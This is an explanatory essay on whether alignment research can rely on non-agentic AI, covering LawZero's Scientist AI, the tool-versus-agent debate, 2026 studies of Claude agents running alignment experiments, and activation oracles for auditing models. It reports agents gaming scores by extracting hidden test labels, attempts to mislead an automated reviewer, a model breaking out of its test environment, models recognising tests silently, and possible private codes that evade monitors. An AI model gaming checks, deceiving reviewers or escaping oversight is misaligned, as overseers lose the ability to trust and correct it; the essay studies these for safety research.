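The designers' definition of safety excludes honest mistakes, and this is the exclusion that matters most for alignment research. They measure safety against the posterior, so a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still miss a hazard that is not evident from the data. For example, a researcher might ask whether a new training method removes hidden objectives from systems more capable than any yet built. The data contain no such systems, so a well-calibrated predictor should report great uncertainty. That is better than false confidence, but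 it gives the researcher little new information.

Someone also has to choose the harmful event $H$. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their design can use a less robust definition, because the predictor never trains on it and only the guardrail and the analysis use $H$. The guardrail would still let through any harms the definition omits.

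The designers place actions such as searching databases and running experiments in the scaffold. Whether this reintroduces agency is a separate question about the whole system. Training the predictor on the results of its own interactions would violate the conditions of the proof.

### What LawZero has built so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of a trained Scientist AI predictor. The only experimental paper on the page, by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues, studied ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of a model's internal activations, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used masking during training, so a model might learn to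 recognise that it is in training by detecting such changes to its activations. This result affects how far people can trust tests of current models, but it provides no evidence that the Scientist AI design works.

Patriquin (2026) visited LawZero in July and reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had about 40 staff and had not decided on its product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia, which it described as essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

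Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment that could be run sooner. Although the full design does not start from a pretrained language model, researchers could take one, train it further on rewritten data with the new objective, and compare its safety and reasoning with those of conventional models. If the rewriting failed to separate facts from claims even in this experiment, that would cast serious doubt on the design before anyone had to estimate $R_{\text{shell}}$. Success would be harder to interpret, because the model would already have learned from ordinary text the human habits that Scientist AI is supposed never to imitate.

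## Whether research needs a system that pursues goals

A predictor such as Scientist AI answers one question at a time, but a research project is a long series of questions, most of which nobody could have written down at the start. A laboratory might build such a predictor and still find that it could not do research. This objection targets the premise that researchers can divide alignment research into tasks for systems without goals. It runs as follows:

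1. Research consists in choosing the next step in the light of the last result.
2. Choosing steps well in order to reach a result is goal pursuit.
3. A system that is good at research is therefore an agent.

### Adaptive choice and small goals

The claim about research is roughly right. Some studies follow a plan fixed in advance, but a plan that responds to results can need far fewer experiments. Suppose a model lies whenever pressure exceeds some threshold, and a researcher wants to find that threshold on a scale of 1,000 levels. Testing every level takes 1,000 experiments, while repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten. Gwern cites the general result from the theory of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. On a simple problem, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ well-chosen examples,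 compared with $1/\varepsilon$ random ones.

The halving procedure also meets the definition of an agent, because it chooses each experiment to narrow the range. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) similarly counts a question-answering system as agentic if it splits up a goal, writes its own intermediate queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even if it has no access to an outside environment. Choosing well towards a result is therefore goal pursuit, but the goal can be very simple. The halving procedure fits in a few lines of code and stops when the range is small enough. Like a chess engine, it is too narrow to have a motive for sabotage.

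The conclusion does not follow from these two claims. Someone or something in the project has to choose the next step, but that could be a person or ordinary code rather than the AI system. The argument also needs the claim that research goes much worse when the AI system does not make these choices.

### Better products and better learners

The best-known case for that further claim is Gwern's essay, which argues that agents will drive tools out of the market and will also be more intelligent. The commercial argument could be right even if tools do excellent research, so it needs separate treatment.

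When a tool's answers must pass through people before they are used, those people can slow the work. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. People can also make the results worse. In chess games where players could consult programs, human partners once contributed a good deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

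Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Drexler expected narrow services to win in the market anyway. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They hold that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent, but that slow and expensive human feedback pushes developers towards autonomy. This pressure affects which systems laboratories will choose for alignment research, because a safety team that approves every step by hand may fall behind a capabilities team that does not. But this is not evidence that tools would fail at the research itself.

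Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can decline to act and merely answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. The proof also compares an agent with a tool working alone, but researchers who use a tool take the actions themselves.

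The essay argues that the advantage is large because a network can learn more efficiently by choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became about as strong as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games never contained.

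Most of these choices don't involve the kind of agency that matters for scheming. One of Gwern's examples is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. Ordinary pretrained language models use it, and they only predict text. A separate program can choose training examples solely to reduce prediction error. Choosing experiments in the world is much closer to what a researcher does, but AlphaGo's success may not carry over to it. A game of Go takes few resources to play and always ends in a clear win or loss, while many questions in alignment research have no such clear way to check an answer.

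### A study of lying in ten steps

How much a project depends on adaptive choice is easier to see in a particular case. Suppose a team wants to know whether a probe can detect lying. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing a text, and outputs a label such as "lying" or "not lying". The project might divide like this:

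| Step | What an AI system could do | Bounded question? | Who chooses what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define lying for this study | Suggest definitions and counterexamples | No | Researcher |
| 2. Find earlier probes and data | Search for papers and summarise them | Yes | Researcher |
| 3. Write situations that tempt the model to lie | Generate 1,000 prompts that fit a description | Yes | Code |
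| 4. Check that the model knows the truth | Ask the same questions neutrally and compare the answers | Yes | Code, which drops cases where the model does not know |
| 5. Label each reply as honest, mistaken or a lie | Apply the definition to each reply | Mostly | Code, which sends doubtful cases to the researcher |
| 6. Train the probe | Try each layer of the network and keep the most accurate probe | Yes | Code |
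| 7. Test the probe on new kinds of lie | Measure its accuracy on each kind | Yes | Researcher |
| 8. Explain its errors | List explanations and estimate their probabilities | Partly | Researcher |
| 9. Test an explanation | Design an experiment that separates it from its rivals | Yes | Researcher, who may return to any earlier step |
| 10. Decide whether the probe detects lying | Argue for and against | No | Researcher |

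Most of the steps are bounded questions, and after four of them a short program can choose the next step. The difficult choices come when the team tests the probe, explains its errors and tests the explanations, perhaps many times. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 96% of replies when the model lies about geography, but only 61% when the model plays a dishonest salesman. The probe may have learned to detect false sentences, in which case it will also flag honest mistakes. It may have learned to detect an instruction to lie, which the geography prompts contained and the salesman prompts did not. Or the test may be wrong, because the salesman's patter doesn't count as lying under the team's definition.

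A program could choose the next experiment using a predictor's answers. One standard rule is to pick the experiment $e$ with the largest expected gain in information,

$$G(e)=H(h)-\sum_r P(r\mid e)\,H(h\mid r,e),$$

where $h$ is the unknown explanation, $r$ is a possible result, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose "false sentences" and "instructions to lie" are the only explanations on the list and are equally probable. The team could show the probe some honest mistakes. If the predictor gives a 90% chance that the probe will flag most of them under the first explanation and 10% under the second, the experiment should yield about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. More geography questions would probably give the same result under either explanation, so they would yield almost nothing.

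Like any question-answering system run in a loop, this combination is an agent with a readable goal. But the formula ranks only the explanations and experiments on its list. If the fault lies in the team's definition of lying, the program will keep selecting informative experiments about the wrong question until someone notices the error.

A collection of alignment research tasks from 2022 helps check this division. Ought, a nonprofit then developing the research assistant Elicit, offered $200 to $2,000 for descriptions of tasks that a language model might do. Each description had to specify an input and an output and include 2 to 20 worked examples. Many submissions resemble rows of the table, such as answering questions about a paper, writing prompts that make a model misbehave, and suggesting experiments that challenge an assumption. One contributor proposed ranking the sub-questions of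 a research topic by importance, which treats even the choice of research direction as a task with an input and an output.

Others worked on the fuzzy steps by criticising answers instead of producing them. In one task, a system reads a description of an objective and suggests what might actually maximise it. Such a system could point out that a proposed definition of lying would count every stage actor as a liar, but it could not settle which definition the team should use.

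The collection also suggests why the division is harder to make than it looks in a table. One contributor tried to write examples of a simple-sounding task, listing the concepts a reader must know before learning a new one. This was much harder than the contributor expected, partly because the right list seemed to depend on the paper in which the concept appeared. Another proposed a search for hidden assumptions in alignment writing and thought that one real discovery could justify reading thousands of false alarms. That system would answer a bounded question, but someone would have to read everything it flagged. Ought itself expected language models to work as parts of larger workflows, and thought that tasks written in isolation would probably be less suited to automation than tasks developed alongside it.

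### Danger in the work itself

Yudkowsky objects to the approach for a different reason. In a published 2021 discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a system that would describe the best plan for reaching a goal in a hypothetical situation, without choosing its words to achieve anything. Yudkowsky argued that this would remove little of the danger, because the danger comes from the power of the search that finds the plan. If only a very powerful search can solve a problem, the resulting plan may be dangerous whether an AI system or a person carries it out.

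A plan from such a search has scored higher than a vast number of alternatives on some measure of success, and the search took no account of anything the measure left out. *Tools want to become agents* gives an example. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources he controls. The tool is one of those resources and may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The tool recommends this because the plan scores well, although it has no goals of its own.

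As with theorem provers, the danger depends on what the system searches over and how well people can check the result. In the study of lying, the searches cover prompts, layers of a network and small experiments, and the worst likely outcome is a bad probe that people trust. A search for a complete plan to make superintelligence safe would cover actions in the world, including those that affect the people who judge the plan. Dividing the research makes each search less powerful.

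Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that the pieces are now too weak to matter. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had named anything an AI system weak enough to be safe could do that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He was writing about a single decisive action, whereas research usually advances through many individually harmless results. The crux is whether people can combine many such results into a method for aligning powerful systems, or whether combining them requires a search as powerful as the one they were trying to avoid.

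*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include a model from OpenAI that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another that came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. These examples are good evidence that systems given a task will find ways to complete it that nobody intended, but weaker evidence about a predictor that developers never train to complete tasks.

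### Agents that ran their own experiments

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when agents make the choices in alignment research. Both used Claude, Anthropic's language model, and came partly from Anthropic's research fellowship, so the company has an interest in the results.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered,

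$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $s$ is the strong model's test score, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's score, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the strong model would score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a strong model that scored 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared findings on a forum, and their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

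The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which let them choose methods that happened to suit the test data. The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the other reached 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea, and that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective measure of success.

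In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods for a small open model. Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and perfect performance. The scores from several benchmarks were combined using an average that fell to zero if the method failed on any one of them.

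The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. But the models became worse at following instructions in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the check for side effects because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

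Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven kinds of misbehaviour. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

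In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on automated behavioural audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The audits covered the same ten kinds of misbehaviour, so the score does not measure alignment in general.

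### Which results depended on the agents' own experiments

The April study's development notes give the most direct evidence that adaptive choice helped. Progress was much worse when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas clustered in a few directions, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, testing, training and analysing. Agents that were free to choose would first run a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea, while those following the sequence rushed into full training. Wen and colleagues saw these patterns across many development runs but did not confirm them at full scale.

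In August, the agents typically needed hours of trial and error to beat the best human idea, which suggests much of their advantage came from iteration. Removing the forum where they read one another's results lowered the share of the gap they closed for sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Finding and summarising papers is a bounded task that a system without goals could do, and the survey seems to have mattered at least as much as the forum. But each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

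In April, the agents did much better when people gave each one a different but vague starting direction, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. In August, 30 runs that began from a researcher's specific idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. People could therefore set the opening direction without slowing the agents down.

Neither study compared its agents with the same model answering bounded questions while a researcher chose every experiment. The results show that agents can do this kind of research well, but not how much worse a competent person would do using the model only as a tool.

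### The cost of keeping the choices elsewhere

If people make the choices, the main drawback is delay. Suppose each round of the lying study takes two hours of computing and the researcher looks at the results twice a day. Twenty rounds would take him ten working days, while an agent could finish them in 40 hours. The delay matters less when experiments are long. If each run took a week, an hour of human thought between runs would add little. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only during days of agentic work and to take many long runs to study, so leaving the choices to people may slow research least on some of the problems that matter most.

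Human choice also protects a project only if the person understands enough to reject the system's suggestions. A researcher who accepts every suggestion slows the project without making it safer. Gwern compares overseers who have lost the skill to check a system to drivers who follow satellite navigation without looking at the road.

A laboratory could instead use agents whose goals end with the task. Genewein and colleagues discuss "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate or short-term rewards and so have less reason to acquire resources or resist being switched off. The August agents were roughly similar. They began each new attempt in a fresh session, with a file listing what they had already tried and how it had scored. This method slows the work only slightly and people can read the file, but it does not prove that the model has no other goals.

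The safety risk of this arrangement is that an agent may cheat during the task. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used that instead of the weak model's labels. Agents also extracted hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The second is a well-designed experiment, and it takes the same skill that makes an agent useful for research.

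In August, monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. Most of these agents had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight attempts the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate may not hold for agents that do try hard, so people still have to check every result.

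The remaining option is to put the choices in a readable scaffold, as Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI. A rigid scaffold would probably lose much of the benefit of adaptive choice, as the fixed sequence did in April. A flexible one could query the predictor after every result for the most informative next experiment, but the predictor's answers would then determine the course of the research. An auditor could find the overall goal in the code but not the reason one experiment was chosen over another, so the system's safety would again depend on the predictor having no goals.

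Bengio and colleagues also require that any trained component that selects tools be rewarded only for making the predictor more accurate, not for any later effects of its choices. This rule excludes rewarding it for a high PGR, which is one of the most direct ways to teach a system to do research. The predictor could still learn from records of past projects. Wen and colleagues note that automated researchers record every failed attempt, which published papers usually leave out, so the agents' records may be some of the best training data for a non-agentic replacement.

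## Systems that answer questions about models and about papers

The team in the study of lying trained a probe to answer one question about a model's activations, and would have needed new labels and another probe for a different question. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers whatever question someone types about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) named these systems in *Activation Oracles* and trained them for four models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Activation oracles fit the definition of a non-agentic system well, because developers train them only on questions whose answers are already known, and nothing that happens after an answer affects the training.

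### How activations get into a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns a token's list of numbers into a new list, called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The activation at the end of a question may encode the topic, the language or the answer the model is about to give, but nobody can tell this by looking at the numbers.

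The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights, which the researchers train. To use it, a researcher runs the original model on some text and saves the activations from one layer. The prompt for the oracle then contains the layer's number, one placeholder character for each saved activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, a piece of code changes the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

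$$\mathbf{h}_i'=\mathbf{h}_i+\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the saved activation, and the bars mean a vector's length. The formula rescales $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the length of $\mathbf{h}_i$ and adds it to $\mathbf{h}_i$, so only the direction of $\mathbf{v}_i$ affects the result. For example, with two numbers per vector instead of 4,096, if $\mathbf{h}_i$ were (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ were (0, 20), then $\mathbf{v}_i$ would be rescaled to (0, 5) and the result would be (3, 9).

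The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the saved activations, and anyone can generate unlimited examples of this kind from ordinary text. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" The remaining 64,000 ask about things like the assistant's tone in conversations where the model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

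Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles using activations only from the original models, then tested them on copies that had been trained further. In one test, a copy was trained on invented biographies of 100 people, and the oracle received only the copy's activations for a sentence giving a person's name. Asked for that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the sentence did not contain the answers, and no training question had required the oracle to find a fact of this kind.

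### Models trained to keep secrets

Auditing games are closer to what alignment research needs. Researchers train a model to hide something, and auditors try to find it. In the game Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The researchers sent such a model the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", which it deflected. They then passed its activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" When the method works, the oracle answers with the word itself, such as "tree".

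The oracle found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second game, the model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and the oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. In a third, a model had learned to assume a particular gender for its user, and the oracle identified that gender about 97% of the time. The earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps, while the oracle needed one question, although the researchers wrote two for each game and kept the better one. On one of the three games, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is", which requires no access to activations.

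A fourth test used models given extra training on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's while both processed a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions of the difference scored 2 out of 5, the same as a specialised method that needed about 100 trial runs of tuning. A score of 2 means the auditor named the subject of the extra training but did not notice that the advice was bad. Higher scores may have been impossible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

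One reason to discount all these results somewhat is that training a model to keep one secret may constantly push its activations in one direction, which would make the model unusually easy to read. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, created a similar push by adding a vector for the concept of pirates to a model's activations, so weakly that the model's text hardly changed. The oracle's answers mentioned "the mysteries of the sea", while a language model that read only the text detected nothing. A model that misbehaves only occasionally might not leave such a steady trace.

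### Vague answers and confident inventions

Jakkli and colleagues also tried oracles on models that nobody had trained to hide anything. They took 77 readings while a model worked through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. They found 49.4% of the answers too generic to be useful, for example that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often wrong. When the model was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle answered that the model was considering the letters in the word "BANANA".

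Their most informative experiment used pairs of problems that were identical except that one lacked a fact needed for the solution. The researchers placed the same neutral phrase, such as "No, because it's a", in the model's reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle only the activations for that phrase. The model's internal state should have differed between the versions, since only one contained all the necessary information. But the oracle's answer about whether information was missing was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. When nothing was missing, its answer was still that something was 59% of the time, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

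Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal state. Most of the training examples teach an oracle to reconstruct nearby words, so it can often recover the text and answer from that, as any reader could. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic, an oracle's answer that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic may be based only on those words. An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen models deny or refuse to discuss facts they have learned about politically sensitive events in China. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what such a model was hiding, its answers revealed more with no activations in the prompt than with them.

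Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the vagueness to the training questions, many of which an oracle could answer only by guessing. They had a language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that the text of the first half would not answer but its activations might. This and three smaller changes raised the chance-corrected score on their new test suite from 0.244 to 0.435. The researchers nevertheless call the capability gains marginal and report that the improved oracles still often invent answers.

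Bauer and colleagues also dispute Jakkli and colleagues' finding that oracles could barely detect when a model was adapting its answer to please the user. They noticed that the Qwen oracles answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question, which puts their accuracy near chance, but still assign "Yes" a somewhat higher probability when it is correct. On a similar task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but it assigned "Yes" a higher probability for the flattering reply in 83% of pairs of one flattering and one ordinary reply. The corresponding figure from Jakkli and colleagues was about 60% at best. The bias toward "No" can explain this lower figure only if Jakkli and colleagues computed it from the oracle's written answers rather than its probabilities. Otherwise, the difference probably comes from the tasks or the models.

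### Checking an answer

The simplest check, asking the oracle how confident it is, does not work. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles playing Taboo. One oracle stated 100% confidence both when it correctly named the word "blue" and when it was wrong. Another wrote "100" essentially every time.

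It worked much better to ask the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the sampling, and use the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. In the "blue" example, this came to 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues used the same idea as a filter. Their oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time, but when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct. Only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, and the researcher gets no answer in the rest.

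Agreement between samples doesn't rule out error, though, because an oracle may tend to give the same answer to different questions. When Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles which number a model was about to output, the oracles answered "10" or "12" for problem after problem in arithmetic, even for 1 + 1, so twenty samples might well have agreed on 12.

Researchers therefore also have to run controls. Suppose an oracle answers that a model considers its own reply false. The researcher can repeat the question with no activations in the prompt, and if the answer stays the same, it came from the oracle's general knowledge or answering biases. The researcher can also supply activations for the same words from a conversation in which the model had been given different facts, to test whether the oracle is responding to anything beyond the words. The question's wording needs a control too. *A Model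 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. An answer that passes these controls is still worth testing with an independent method, such as a probe, before anyone relies on it.

### Concepts that the oracle does not report

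These checks cover only the statements an oracle makes, and its omissions may matter more for safety. On Taboo, wrong answers were mostly generic words like "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. Torrielli and colleagues returned to these cases and had the oracle assign a probability to each of the 20 possible words. The correct word ranked first in a third to a half of the cases. In those cases, the information had reached the oracle, but its written answer was still wrong, usually a generic word. This method requires a list of possible answers, which auditors don't have when they are looking for an unknown objective.

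Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can also fail to report a particular concept while still reporting others, even though other methods can detect the missing concept inside the oracle. They conclude that training shapes what an oracle reports as well as what it can read. This failure can be explained without a hidden goal, so an oracle that lacks goals may still give incomplete answers.

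An oracle's failure to report a problem is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that an oracle would report such an objective 21% of the time, its success rate on Taboo, and would never raise a false alarm. If the oracle reports nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. A report that passes the controls would change the auditor's estimate far more, so oracles are better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out.

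### From labels for neurons to descriptions without a question

Language models were used to describe parts of other networks before they could answer questions about activations. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons, which are single units of a network that each output one number per token. GPT-4 read passages marked with one neuron's outputs and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's outputs on other passages using only the description, and the description's score measured how closely the predictions tracked the real outputs. The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

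Many neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a much larger number of "features", only a few of which are active on any token. Features are often easier to describe than neurons, and labelling them has become routine. In a side experiment, Karvonen and colleagues generated labels for the first 20,000 features at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B and kept those that passed an automatic test, about 15,000 per layer. This cost roughly $1,000. Adding the labels to the oracle's training data gave mixed results. A label also describes what one feature does across many texts, whereas a researcher usually wants to know what the model is doing in a particular text.

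The strongest successor so far drops the question altogether. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use much the same test as the 2023 study, but as a training objective. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

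$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \mathbf{h}-R(z)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, so developers can train on any text.

The lack of a question also makes the output better evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the message contained any plausible clue. If someone had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, "yes" might have been just a guess based on the question, but here nobody had mentioned Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

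Anthropic, which employs the researchers, used the method before releasing Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The researchers read descriptions at 50 points in each conversation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated recognition in more than 5% of conversations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its text. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate of indicated recognition fell or stayed the same. No one can observe what the model represents about its situation, so these figures show only that the measure moves in the expected direction. The method also missed some cases on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where the model wrote that it suspected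 a test more often than the descriptions indicated.

The descriptions also contain inventions, and training did not make these less frequent. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Researchers can also test a description by editing it. One description, taken at the end of a line of verse, suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because the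 researchers could use the description to predict the effect of the intervention.

The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, which advocates of goal-free systems distrust. The reward depends only on whether another network can recover an activation from the verbaliser's description, so the training does not reward influencing a reader. It could, however, reward the two networks for developing a private code that looks like English but carries other information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, because the reconstructions became only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. But in some early runs that skipped an initial stage of training on summaries, the descriptions collapsed into garbled text while the reconstructions improved, and the researchers think enough further training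 would probably produce a code.

The method also did well in an auditing game, where agents investigated a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this. Agents that could read the descriptions worked out the cause without seeing any of the model's training data, while agents using sparse autoencoders did not reliably do so. But when agents could search the model's pretraining documents, the search alone was so effective that the descriptions added nothing.

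In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the question-answering oracle receives activations from every layer of the model, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used one layer at a time.

### Questions about papers

Systems that answer questions about papers are older and more widely used than those that answer questions about models. A typical system searches a collection of papers for relevant passages, then has a language model write an answer that cites them. Earlier language models often answered from memory and made up their references, so an evaluation has to measure separately whether the answer is correct and whether the cited papers support it.

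*Synthesizing Scientific Literature with Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft and searches again to fill the gaps. The researchers compared it with other systems on nearly 3,000 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. On questions that required combining several papers, a version built on a small model with 8 billion parameters scored about 6% higher for correctness than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. GPT-4o invented between 78% and 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Experts preferred the small version's answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 70% of the time when it used OpenScholar's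 search system and 32% of the time when it did not. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these results are better evidence for the value of searching than for the error rates of current systems.

A citation is accurate if the paper says what the answer claims, but the paper may still be wrong or incomplete. For example, papers disagree about how well activation oracles detect flattery. A system that found only the paper by Jakkli and colleagues could answer "barely", while one that found only the paper by Bauer and colleagues could answer "fairly well", and either citation would be accurate. A good system would return both papers, but the researcher would still have to notice that the studies used different tasks and perhaps calculated the score differently.

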